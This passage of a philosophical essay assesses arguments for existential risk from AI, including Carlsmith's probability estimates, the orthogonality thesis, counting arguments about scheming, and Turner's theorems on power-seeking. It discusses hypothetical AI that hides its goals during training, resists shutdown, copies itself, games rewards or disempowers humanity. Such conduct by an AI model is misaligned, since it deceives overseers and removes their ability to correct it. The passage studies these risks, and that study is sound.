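Carlsmith's 5% isn't directly comparable with Bostrom's conclusion, because it includes the chance that nobody can build such systems by 2070, whereas Bostrom assumes that somebody has built one. If premise 1 is set to 100% and the other figures are unchanged, the product is about 8%. If premise 2 is also set to 100%, it is about 10%. Anyone who thinks the last few years have made premise 1 nearly certain should therefore start from about 8%, even if their view of the other premises hasn't changed.

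He told readers to treat the numbers as very tentative. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. He also regarded the product as a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises was false, for instance if somebody built a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases.

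The 5% no longer represents Carlsmith's opinion. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%, but he left the six original figures in place, so the report does not show which of them had changed. He later cut the report to less than half its length for *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, eds., 2025). In the conclusion of the shorter version, he puts the risk that he will live to see AI systems permanently disempower the human species at more than 10%. He thinks it more likely than not that powerful AI agents will become feasible in his lifetime. He gives no numbers there for the later steps, but finds it "quite plausible" that it will be difficult to keep such systems from seeking power, and plausible that people will deploy them anyway and then fail to correct the problem.

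Others have reached different results with the same six premises. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher writing in the Alignment Newsletter, assigned his own probabilities before looking at Carlsmith's. He got 3%, then raised it to about 4% because he thought he had made the one for premise 4 too low. Shah was a little more optimistic than Carlsmith about possible remedies, but he considered the difference tiny compared with the uncertainty in either figure.

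### Whether multiplying steps understates the risk

Nate Soares of MIRI thought that Carlsmith's 5% estimate was far too low and that the form of the argument was partly responsible. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Soares 2021), he observed that a person who wants to look reasonably uncertain will assign each step a probability near one half. Six such steps give 1 in 64, or about 1.6%, and three give 1 in 8, or 12.5%. Carlsmith's estimate lies between the two, and Soares worried that it resulted from the number of steps rather than the facts about AI.

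The "multiple stage fallacy", a name Carlsmith credits to Yudkowsky, is the mistake of giving later steps the probabilities they seemed to have at the outset, without fully imagining that the earlier steps have already happened. Soares argues that if the first few steps on a list written in advance do happen, there is probably an underlying cause that will tend to make the remaining steps happen too. His example of the fallacy is the forecaster Nate Silver's stage-by-stage estimate of Donald Trump's chances of winning a presidential nomination.

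An invented case shows how large the effect can be. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the world is unsafe, in the sense that each of six steps towards catastrophe has a 95% chance of happening. Otherwise it is fairly safe, and each step has a 30% chance. Within either kind of world, the steps are independent. Somebody who doesn't know which kind of world this is should give each step, considered alone, a probability of about one half (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.495). Multiplying six of these gives 1.5%. But the true probability of all six is

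0.3 × 0.95⁶ + 0.7 × 0.3⁶ ≈ 0.22,

or 22%. Each step that happens is evidence that the world is unsafe, so the correct conditional probabilities rise from about 50% for the first step to 67%, 83%, 91%, 94% and 95%. Their product is also 22%. The multiplication was sound, and the error was in using 50% every time.

Soares also objected to which outcome Carlsmith chose to break into steps. In an appendix, Carlsmith restates his argument in positive terms and arrives at a 95% chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe. Soares points out that in this version any one of several lucky facts is enough for survival, so the method raises the estimated chance of survival. He suggests that survival might instead require at least 20 years to prepare, an alignment problem that turns out to be fairly easy, and a research culture that takes the problem seriously and competently. Probabilities of 50%, 75%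 and 60% for these, which Soares says are not his own figures, would give a 22.5% chance of survival. He wants people to compare a list of everything that must go wrong for a catastrophe with a list of everything that must go right for survival.

Soares later went further in this direction. According to the Effective Altruism Forum entry *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, he came to treat the risk as a set of conditions, any one of which could cause catastrophe, whereas Carlsmith requires six conditions to hold at once.

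Carlsmith anticipated part of the criticism. He noted in his report that it is hard to imagine earlier premises as true, and that the result is sensitive to the number of premises. He also warned that stating an argument in very few steps can hide how many things it requires. As a check, he restated the argument with three premises and gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. He admitted that this was a weak check, since he had grown used to thinking about the original six.

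In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith argued that some claims do require many things to happen, such as a prediction that you will be hit by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. Nobody should raise the probability of that prediction by refusing to count its parts. He thinks we should divide an argument where its real uncertainties lie and, if an underlying cause links several steps, make that cause a premise. He did not expect catastrophes that bypass his premises to account for most of the risk, because nearly any story of an AI takeover includes huge damage, disempowerment and a hard alignment problem. He also answered that humanity might well survive even if one of the three requirements for survival is not met. For example, people could have less than 20 years and still succeed.

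He also conceded that he was thinking of raising his probability for premise 5, because AI systems that had already done a trillion dollars of damage might be likely to go on to take over. He agreed that a shared cause, such as very rapid AI progress or general incompetence in society, could raise the later probabilities. But he saw little reason to expect the technical difficulty of alignment to correlate with how soon advanced AI arrives or how well society responds.

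The objection identifies a real source of error, but it explains less of the disagreement than it may seem to. When Soares put his own numbers into the six-premise version, he got about 69%, eight percentage points lower than the 77% he got from the three-premise version. Both answers are more than thirteen times Carlsmith's. Soares and Carlsmith differed most on premise 3, which Soares put at 90% and Carlsmith at 40%, and premise 5, which Soares put at 95% and Carlsmith at 40%. Those two premises alone account for a more than fivefold difference between their answers.

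Carlsmith attributed the difference between his estimate and Soares's to many specific matters on which he was more hopeful, including how hard alignment would be, how suddenly AI capabilities would grow and how sensibly people would react. Soares could say that the format led Carlsmith to choose numbers near the middle. That may be true, but it is a claim about Carlsmith's reasoning, and settling it requires looking at the evidence for premises 3 and 5. Soares also can't treat Carlsmith's later increase to above 10% as an admission, because Carlsmith gave no reason for it in his note.

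### The argument as a defeasible case

It may seem unfair to hold Bostrom to the standard of deductive proof, since hardly any argument about the future could meet it and he claimed only that catastrophe was plausible. An argument is *defeasible* if it gives a good reason for its conclusion but further information could take that reason away. For example, smoke coming from a neighbour's window is a good reason to think that the house is on fire, until we learn that the neighbour burnt some toast. If Bostrom's argument is defeasible, the benevolent superintelligence is an example of such further information rather than a refutation.

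This is the right way to read the passage. On this reading, if the theses are true and the paperclip story is possible, it does follow that nobody may simply assume a superintelligence would be safe. The orthogonality thesis rules out assuming that any mind so intelligent would also be wise and kind, and instrumental convergence rules out assuming that a machine with a pointless goal would at least be harmless.

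But losing a reason for confidence does not by itself provide a reason for fear. Bostrom's positive reasons for expecting trouble are his claims about how technically easy it is to build a system with simple goals, the treacherous turn, and systems that fulfil benevolent-sounding goals literally. The defeasible case depends on these claims at least as much as on the three theses. A critic could accept the theses, reject all of these claims, and have little left to worry about.

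The word "plausible" also needs a precise meaning. If it means only that nobody can rule the outcome out, then catastrophe is plausible, but so is a superintelligence that cures every disease. If it means probable enough to justify burdensome precautions, a few per cent might be enough when the possible loss is humanity's whole future. The three theses cannot establish even a probability of a few per cent without the further premises. Carlsmith's attempt to assign probabilities to those premises is therefore useful, even though the numbers are so unstable.

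Anyone who answers the countermodel by saying that Bostrom only meant to make catastrophe plausible can't then cite the same three theses in support of a 90% forecast. MIRI's forecast depends on a further judgement about how poor present methods are. A defeasible argument can also lose its force while its premises remain true. If engineers found that training reliably gave even very capable AI systems the intended goals, the three theses would be no less true, but there would be much less reason to fear the first superintelligence.

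## Orthogonality and the goals a superintelligence would probably have

The danger from the first superintelligence would depend largely on what it valued. Of Bostrom's three theses, only the orthogonality thesis is about final goals. He states it as a much weaker claim than the one people often cite it for, that a benevolent superintelligence would be a lucky accident.

### The thesis and the grounds for it

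In his 2012 paper, Bostrom describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", so nearly any combination of the two is logically possible. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent system with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

The orthogonality thesis rests mainly on Bostrom's definition of intelligence as skill at finding means to ends, which an agent can use for any end. A chess program that is good at finding winning moves could use the same search to find losing ones if its programmer reversed the scores for winning and losing.

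Bostrom also argues that minds can differ much more than human minds do. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different, but their brains had nearly the same architecture, and their minds were similar compared with the full range of possible minds. Even an alien would probably care about things like food, injury or its young, because it would have evolved, but an artificial mind need not care about any of these for its own sake.

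One objection to the orthogonality thesis is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover moral truths, and that believing them would move it to act. David Hume held that beliefs never motivate anyone without a desire. If he was right, the objection fails. Bostrom thinks the thesis can hold even if Hume was wrong. An agent might have other desires strong enough to override its moral beliefs, or it might be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring such beliefs. It might even work so differently from humans that it has nothing corresponding to a belief or a desire.

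Bostrom illustrates his distinction between intelligence and rationality with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on any other day. Parfit considered this preference irrational, but the man could still be brilliant at planning, and could book all his dental appointments for Tuesdays.

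### What the thesis leaves open

All of this is about which agents could exist. Three stronger claims are easy to confuse with it:

- **Every goal is equally easy to build in.** Bostrom denies this, as his remark about the ease of a pi-calculating goal shows.
- **Goals are statistically independent of intelligence.** Any level of wealth can go with any taste in music, but opera audiences may still be richer than average. Benevolence could likewise be the norm among superintelligences.
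- **A random goal is what we should expect.** Bostrom points out in the same paper that goals may be predictable. Competent designers would produce a system with the goal they had chosen, and a system copied from a human brain might inherit that person's motives.

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that writers on AI risk exaggerate the chance of hostile AI by switching between the modest thesis and a bolder one, and that this may lead people to give work on AI too much priority. The charge doesn't quite fit Bostrom, who gives a separate reason to expect a simple goal, namely that it is technically easier to build. But he had in mind a programmer who writes the goal in code, and it is unclear how far that reason applies to systems that get their goals from training.

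The modest thesis still matters to the argument because, if it is true, we can't assume that great intelligence brings good values. In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, Fox and Shulman (2010) consider several ways intelligence might make a system kinder. The system might find kindness useful, have a lasting disposition to be kind, or come to value human welfare for its own sake. Fox and Shulman conclude that each of these is either insufficient or unlikely unless the designers deliberately aim for it.

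Dung (2024), in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few of the twentieth century's great scientists and intellectuals supported the Nazis, although Werner Heisenberg may have been an exception. This may suggest a link between intelligence and decency, but it is weak evidence about a machine that has neither a human brain nor a human upbringing, as all these people had.

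### Counting possible goals

People often use a counting argument to get from "could have almost any goal" to "probably has a bad one". *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026), an online post that criticises this reasoning, sets it out roughly as follows. A superintelligence will end up with one of a vast number of possible goals, only a tiny fraction of which are compatible with human survival. Unless we have good reason to think that training strongly favours those few, the system will probably end up with a goal that isn't compatible with human survival, and everyone will die.

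The step from "few" to "unlikely" relies on the *principle of indifference*, the rule that we should give every possibility the same probability when we have no reason to favour any of them. This works for a fair die because everybody agrees that it has six sides, but there is no such agreement about what counts as one possible goal.

If a system's final goal must be either human welfare or the production of one of nine office supplies, and we know nothing else about it, the probability we assign to human welfare depends on how we group the possibilities. It is 1/10 if we treat all ten goals as equally likely, but 1/2 if we treat human welfare and office supplies as two equally likely categories.

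| Grouping | Possibilities | Friendly ones | Probability of a friendly goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare, or office supplies of any kind | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| Welfare, or one of nine supplies | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| 90 versions of welfare, or one of nine supplies | 99 | 90 | about 91% |
| 90 versions of welfare, or one of nine supplies in 100 sizes each | 990 | 90 | about 9% |

For instance, the versions of welfare might weigh freedom against happiness differently. The system stays the same from row to row, and we learn nothing new about it.

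More careful definitions do not always remove the problem. The 2026 post illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely it is that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle drawn inside the circle. If we pick two random points on the circumference and join them, the answer is 1/3. If we pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, the answer is 1/2. If we pick the chord's midpoint at random from the whole disc, the answer is 1/4, because the chord is longer than the side only when its midpoint falls inside a central circle with half the radius, and so a quarter of the area. Each method assumes that a different quantity is uniformly distributed, and the wording of the question is consistent with all three.

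A commenter on the post objected that friendly goals would be rare under almost any grouping, and that making them common requires putting specific information about human welfare into the grouping, as the third row of the table does. The author replied that this is also a counting argument, but about groupings instead of goals, and compared it to counting DNA sequences. Perhaps only a tiny fraction of the sequences that could produce a creature at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet it isn't hard for a selection process to produce legs.

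The commenter's point has some force, because human welfare is a complicated thing to aim at and nobody should expect a system to value it by chance. But developers do not choose goals by chance. Let *f* be the share of possible goals that are friendly, and suppose that the way people build the system makes each friendly goal *w* times as likely as each unfriendly one. The probability of a friendly goal is then

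*fw* / (*fw* + 1 − *f*).

If one goal in a million is friendly and *w* is also a million, the probability of a friendly goal is about 50%. If *w* is a hundred million, it is about 99%. The count therefore helps show how strong the selection would have to be, but not how strong it is. The post's author accepts that counting provides some evidence, but thinks we should give it less weight the further the counting is from how people train these systems.

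### Belrose and Pope's parody

Selection by a factor of many millions is plausible, because ordinary training achieves far more than that on some tasks. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, use this fact to attack a counting argument from Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs*. A schemer is a system that hides its real goals and behaves well in training so that it can gain power later. Carlsmith argues that a very wide range of goals could lead a system to scheme, while a system that gets high reward without scheming needs fairly specific goals, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

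Belrose and Pope reply with a parody. Many more functions fit a set of training examples and fail on everything else than follow the general pattern, so by the same reasoning a neural network should nearly always memorise its examples. In one experiment, researchers trained a network to add four-digit numbers, using 992 of the 100 million possible problems. Each problem has 19,999 possible answers, so 19,999 raised to the power of 99,999,008 functions get all the training examples right. Almost all of these functions fail on new problems, but the network learned to solve new problems.

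Neural networks can fit their training data and still fail on new data. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to do badly on unseen examples, and some fitted their training data almost perfectly but were right only about half the time on new data. Ordinary training on the same task produced a network that was right 98.5% of the time. Belrose and Pope conclude that training is more likely to produce some of the networks that fit the data than others, and that counting arguments for scheming fail for the same reason.

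The AI safety researchers Evan Hubinger and Steven Byrnes responded that the parody should count the ways of setting a network's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), not the functions that those settings produce. Suppose the parameters are 1,000 bits. If a general rule for addition takes up 100 bits, the other 900 can take any values, so 2⁹⁰⁰ settings contain the rule. If a table of memorised examples takes up 600 bits, only 2⁴⁰⁰ settings contain the table, including every way they might answer new problems. The rule is in 2⁵⁰⁰ times as many settings as the table, so counting settings correctly predicts that the network will learn to add.

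Byrnes thinks that the corrected count still favours bad goals. In his comment on the essay, he compares the instruction "the goal is helpfulness" with the shorter instruction "the goal is", followed by random contents. The shorter one leaves more bits free and would nearly always produce a strange goal. He adds that success in training is weak evidence about a powerful system's goals, since a schemer would also give the right answers. Another commenter asked what counting adds once each possibility is weighted by its simplicity. This is a fair question, because the dispute is then about what counts as simple in training.

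Byrnes's comparison also treats the goal as a separate item that could have been filled in differently. Belrose and Pope doubt that networks would develop such a "goal slot". A planning engine that could serve any goal would have to store a lot of information irrelevant to its actual goal, and they think training would favour something more specialised. On their view, a network learns many habits that different situations trigger, and its goal is just a convenient description of the resulting behaviour. Even if they are right, the orthogonality thesis could still be true, since it covers agents that nobody would ever train, but it would be much less useful for predicting what training produces. It is unclear whether their view would hold for a superintelligence that made plans over many years, which would presumably need some representation of what the plans were for.

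Carlsmith told Belrose and Pope that he finds a vaguer version of his argument more persuasive. In this version, training seems to have lots of ways to produce a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless somebody can explain why it won't happen. Belrose and Pope answer that people could once have said the same about models memorising their training data. They would put the probability of scheming emerging spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

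Belrose and Pope's criticism works against any argument that depends on counting alone. But the 0.1% needs separate support, because refuting an argument for a high probability does not establish a low one. If you know only that your keys are in one of 200 identical lockers, it is sensible to think they're probably not in the first one you try, despite the paradoxes of indifference. Belrose and Pope briefly give some positive reasons for thinking that training disfavours scheming, such as the tendency of networks to change their outputs only gradually as their inputs change. Their figure depends on such reasons. It also covers only scheming, and a system could have harmful goals without hiding them.

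### Whether the argument equivocates about intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. They reconstruct the argument from two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. Both seem true to them, but only if the first is about general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater, and the second is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve a given goal. General intelligence includes the ability to reflect on one's goals and revise them. If the premises use different senses of "intelligence", no conclusion follows from combining them.

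Müller and Cannon argue from what a game-playing program would need in order to become dangerous. A program that considers only the board can be superhuman at chess or Go without threatening anybody. To be a threat, it would have to realise that it can't win if somebody turns it off, or that taking control of the world could improve its chances. But a system that can think that far beyond the game should also be able to realise that some things matter more than winning. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to suppose that it would have the first kind of thought but not the second.

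In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström replied that a superintelligence could have both kinds of thought, and that its choice of goal would depend on the standard it used to judge goals. He imagines a paperclip maximiser considering whether to devote itself to preserving ecosystems instead. Its only criterion for deciding which goal is better is the number of paperclips, so it should nearly always keep its present goal.

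He describes one exception. A more powerful AI threatens to destroy the system and every paperclip it can find unless the system adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal. If the system obeys, the other AI will maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The system would change its goal because doing so would result in more paperclips.

Häggström deals with Müller and Cannon's moral examples in the same way. Suppose a Go program measures utility only in games won. The claim that killing everyone has negative utility is then false by the program's measure, provided the number of wins stays the same. Greater intelligence would make the program less likely to accept that false claim, just as it would make it less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese.

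If this reply is right, the argument does not equivocate, because a system could have general intelligence, with all the power that brings, and reflect on its goals without changing them. Müller and Cannon also read too much into the thesis. They write that it rules out a superintelligence being more likely than other beings to reach a particular ethical insight, but that would follow only if the thesis were that goals and intelligence are statistically independent.

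The best evidence that a superintelligence would revise its final goals is that people revise theirs. Dung suggests that a machine's final goal may be more like our drives for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. Alternatively, Dung suggests, goals and intelligence may be independent in machines but not in humans. Häggström thinks people change their goals partly because they are confused about what they want. He admits that human experience gives some reason to expect a superintelligence to reflect on its final goals, but considers the question open.

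Both replies work best for an agent with a single, clear final goal. A system with several vague and conflicting goals could use some of them to criticise the others, as people do, and might end up with different ones. Müller and Cannon would be right that such a system's goals were not fixed, but they would still have to show that reflection would lead it to goals that are good for us. The theorem-proving system in the earlier example might decide that its slight concern for people was an inconsistency and get rid of it.

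Müller and Cannon accept that a system with only instrumental intelligence could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly, and they do not conclude that advanced AI is safe. They also say they could be wrong and that existential risk from AI is worth investigating because so much is at stake.

### Whether a superintelligence would follow moral truth

In his reply, Häggström assumes that a system can judge goals only by its present goal. This assumption would be false if there were moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent would discover and obey. He calls this possibility the "Moral Realism Tall Order" because it requires three contested claims to all be true. Moral truths must exist independently of anybody's goals (moral realism), a sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to learn them, and knowing them must compel the agent to act on them (a strong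 form of moral internalism).

Häggström admits that part of his case would then be circular. When somebody asked him why the paperclip maximiser couldn't see that ecosystems are worth more than paperclips, he answered that a system which switched goals for that reason had never really had the goal of maximising paperclips. He was assuming that a superintelligence can have such a stable final goal, which a believer in the Tall Order would deny. He is sceptical of the Tall Order but gives it some probability, which lowers his estimate of the risk, though not to zero.

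There are also positions between the orthogonality thesis and the Tall Order. Stuart Armstrong, another writer on AI risk, suggested to Häggström asking how many different goals a superintelligence might settle on after reflection. Almost any goal could be stable if the orthogonality thesis is right, but only one if the Tall Order is right. If the number is in between, developers could not choose just any goal, but they could try to start the system close to a good stable one.

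Dung considers the Tall Order at more length. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, about 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41% towards internalism. If the two views were independent, about 27% of these specialists would hold both. Dung thinks that realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, which would make the true share lower. Many internalists hold a weaker version of internalism, on which moral judgements motivate only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence might be neither.

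For the sake of argument, Dung grants the strong view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right has some motivation to do it. The usual counterexample is the amoralist, such as a professor of ethics who gives excellent moral advice but feels no inclination to follow it. Strong internalists do not usually deny that such people could exist, but say they are not making genuine moral judgements, perhaps because they use moral words without fully meaning them. Dung applies the same reasoning to a machine that says killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. If strong internalism is true, this machine has not made a sincere moral judgement, but it is just as dangerous.

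Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires superiority only in "virtually all" domains, so a machine incapable of genuine moral judgement could still qualify. A critic might insist on superiority in every domain, which would exclude such a machine, but it would be just as dangerous if it were better than us at everything else.

Moral truth might also be bad for humans. Bostrom discusses the possibility that morality requires maximising pleasure. A system that followed this morality would convert matter, including us, into whatever arrangement produced the most pleasure per kilogram. He suggests a compromise in which humans keep the Milky Way, while almost all of the other galaxies are used to produce pleasure. A system that obeyed morality would agree to this only if morality permitted it. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be the best outcome,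 but add that a superintelligence might reach that conclusion without harming anybody.

The philosopher Peter Railton has a more modest hypothesis that could matter more to the argument. According to Dung, Railton suggests that learning to respond properly to evidence and learning to respond properly to moral considerations depend on each other, and evidence about psychopaths gives this some support. If this were true of machines, systems that became superintelligent would usually acquire moral abilities too. Exceptions would be possible, so the orthogonality thesis could still be true, but the first superintelligence would be much less likely to have a monstrous goal.

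Dung answers that a system could have moral abilities and not care about using them. This reply works if Railton means only the ability to recognise what is right, but it is less convincing if responding properly to a moral consideration includes giving it some weight in deciding what to do.

Dung's other evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which developers train a system by rewarding it for some result. They can train systems to be very good at earning almost any reward, including silly ones. Some video-game systems, for example, have learned to go round in circles collecting points instead of playing the game properly. In such cases, skill and goal seem independent. Dung leaves open whether rewarding almost anything could also produce the ability to solve a wide range of complex real-world problems. If only certain rewards worked, a superintelligence's abilities would limit the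 goals it could have acquired, but those goals would not necessarily be good for us.

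## Instrumental convergence and whether agents would seek power

We usually predict what people will do from what they want, but under the orthogonality thesis a superintelligence could want almost anything. Bostrom therefore bases his predictions on means rather than ends. A spy, a missionary and a treasure hunter in a foreign city have different aims, but all of them need money and need to stay out of prison. If artificial agents are similar, we could predict part of their behaviour while knowing almost nothing about their final goals. Bostrom expects such predictions to become more useful as agents become more intelligent, because a more intelligent agent is more likely to notice which means would help it.

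### From drives to convergent goals

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this argument before Bostrom did, in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008). He begins with a chess-playing robot, which he argues would be dangerous unless it were designed very carefully. It would resist anyone who tried to turn it off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anybody's safety. It would do these things without being programmed to, because a robot whose goal is to win as many games as possible can't win any while it is switched off, and can search more moves if it controls more computers.

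Omohundro calls tendencies like these "drives". His list also includes self-improvement, rationality, protecting one's *utility function* (the rule by which an agent scores outcomes), and avoiding counterfeit utility, which a chess robot would get by editing its own record of wins. He explains the drive for resources in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), an essay on his website Self-Aware Systems. Most goals require physical and computational resources, and having more usually makes a better outcome possible. He defines a drive as a tendency that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", so a robot whose makers had taught it to accept shutdown would not be a counterexample.

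Bostrom adopted the idea in 2012 but avoided the word "drive" because it suggests that the agent feels an urge. An agent can pursue an instrumental goal without feeling one, as people do when they file their tax returns.

Instrumental reasoning can also give an agent reason not to pursue a particular instrumental goal. An agent whose goal extends into the future usually has reason to survive and pursue it, but a program that can copy itself has little reason to protect any one copy. Bostrom thinks keeping one's final goals is in a sense more fundamental than survival, but an agent might still have reason to change them. It might make promise-keeping a final goal, and let others verify this, so that they would trust it to honour a deal. It might also delete part of a complicated goal if storing that part used more resources than it was ever likely to be worth.

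### Three claims inside the thesis

Bostrom's definition moves from the usefulness of certain instrumental goals to the claim that many agents are likely to pursue them. These two claims can come apart, and the case for catastrophe needs a third. The philosopher David Thorstad separates all three. If we take power as the instrumental goal, the three claims in Thorstad (2026), *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, are:

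- **Goal Realization.** Power would increase the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals.
- **Goal Pursuit.** A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.** A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power to such a degree that their success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Thorstad says that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. So an agent may choose not to pursue something that would be very useful to it. Even when agents do pursue something useful, the degree can vary. Thorstad pursues money, in that he hopes his employer will pay him every month, but he has no wish to rule the world. He thinks most people would find world domination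 rather unappealing, regardless of their slim chances of achieving it.

His objection is that agents have several goals and will not usually sacrifice all the others for one. A defender could answer that an expected utility maximiser combines all its goals into a single ranking and maximises that. This is true, but it doesn't support the inference, because the agent's concern for other people is then part of what it maximises. The important question is how much weight that concern has. Omohundro's chess robot behaves so badly because it gives that concern no weight.

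A system could also do terrible things while giving people some weight. Thorstad describes two ways this could happen. In "catastrophic underweighting", the agent minds the disempowerment of humanity much less than it should. In "rapid swamping", it values something else so highly that an achievable amount of it outweighs the loss. Suppose a system counts human disempowerment as a loss of 100 units and each extra paperclip as a gain of one millionth of a unit. More than 100 million extra paperclips would outweigh the loss, and control of the Earth would allow far more than that. But if the total value of extra paperclips levelled off at 50 units, no number of them would be enough.

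Most misalignment could be much milder than the argument needs. A system that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but this gives no reason to expect it to disempower anybody. Thorstad accepts that training can produce unintended goals. In one experiment, an agent trained to open chests with keys also came to value the keys, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. But he thinks no known case of this sort comes close to the misalignment the argument requires.

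He also asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research. It said no, and gave the right moral reasons. The answer is evidence that the model understands what people want, which the paperclip maximiser in Bostrom's story also understands. It is weaker evidence about what a system would do with real power.

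### A theorem about keeping options open

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies mathematically how wide the "wide range" of goals is, which examples like the chess robot cannot show. It uses a model called a Markov decision process, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states. In each state, the agent collects a reward and chooses an action, which determines the next state, perhaps with some randomness. A *reward function* assigns a number to every state. An *optimal policy* is a rule for choosing actions that earns the most reward over time, where later rewards may count for less than earlier ones.

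In their main example, the agent starts at a junction with three exits. The right exit leads to a room with two places, and the agent can stay in either or move between them. The left exit leads to a room that also has two places, but the agent can stay in only one of them and must return to it immediately after visiting the other. The third exit leads to permanent shutdown. The agent cannot return to the junction after leaving it.

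Which exit is best depends on the rewards. Turner and colleagues define "most" reward functions using *permutations*, the different ways of shuffling a reward function's rewards among the states. They say that one exit is better than another for most reward functions if, for every reward function, the first exit is better under at least as many permutations as the second.

By this test, the right room does better than the left room. Anything the agent can do in the left room has a counterpart in the right room, which also offers a second place to stay. If some set of rewards makes left the better exit, swapping the rewards in the left room with those of their counterparts makes right the better exit. Each shuffle that favours left can therefore be paired with a different one that favours right, so at least as many shuffles favour right as left.

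A small case shows roughly how large the effect is. Suppose the agent cares only about its long-run average reward, so that only shutdown and the four places in the rooms matter. The rewards 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 can be assigned to these in 120 orders. Right is the best exit in 60 of them, left in 36 and shutdown in 30. (These add up to 126 because six orders produce a tie, which counts for both exits.) Three quarters of the orders therefore give the agent a reason to avoid shutdown, although the set-up assigns no value to survival.

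Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there on average, across a range of reward functions. In symbols, the power of state *s* is

((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

Here γ is the discount rate, a number between 0 and 1 that is higher for a more patient agent, *V*\*(*s*) is the most reward the agent could collect starting from *s*, and E is the average over reward functions. The agent gets no credit for the state it is already in, so the formula subtracts the reward there, *R*(*s*). The fraction at the front keeps the total from growing without limit as the agent becomes more patient. If each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. A place in the right room has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. For a very patient agent, the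 place in the left room where it can stay has a power of about 0.58.

For agents that maximise their long-run average reward, the theorem covers many environments with a permanent off state. In the video game Pac-Man, a player caught by a ghost ends up in a single "game over" state, while a player who stays alive can reach thousands of others. Dodging the ghost is therefore better under most reward functions, even though most of them are nothing like the game's usual score.

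The theorem has limits, several of which Turner and colleagues point out. It concerns optimal behaviour in a finite, fully observable world, while most real tasks are only partly observable and even superhuman systems are rarely optimal. In one environment they construct, seeking power would be a detour for most reward functions. They conjecture that very patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but say they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers others. A footnote to one version of the paper, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Turner et al. formal results*, adds that a reward function only sometimes roughly describes a trained agent's goals.

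Later theorems relaxed some of these assumptions. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) dropped the requirement that agents be even approximately optimal, and found similar tendencies in many "retargetable" decision-making procedures, roughly those that someone can redirect by changing the goal. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar argued that an agent that learns some goal consistent with its training would be likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Clark (2026) notes in *The Veto Variable* that this too is a mathematical argument, not an experiment.

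### Thorstad's objections to the theorem

Thorstad does not dispute the mathematics. One of his objections is that the theorem supports the wrong premise. Whether an agent would resist shutdown matters if it is already trying to disempower humanity, since people might otherwise switch it off. But resistance to shutdown doesn't show that agents would try to disempower humanity in the first place. Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and an agent could want that ability in order to save the whales. An agent might also keep its options open without hurting anyone. Thorstad cites the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow's suggestion that disempowering people could even close off options, because it might leave fewer agents to interact with.

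I think this objection is right about Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, but the theorem still has some use. Bostrom's argument also needs a reason why people could not correct a system after discovering they had given it the wrong goals, and a general tendency to avoid shutdown would be one. This tendency would make a mistake in value-loading harder to undo, though we could not infer from it how bad the mistake was.

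In his next objection, Thorstad modifies the two rooms by replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move between freely but never leave. Each state represents a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of each room, and by the theorem most reward functions favour entering it. If Dreamland has 996 states and the two rooms have four places between them, a random shuffle of 1,000 different rewards puts the highest one in Dreamland 99.6% of the time.

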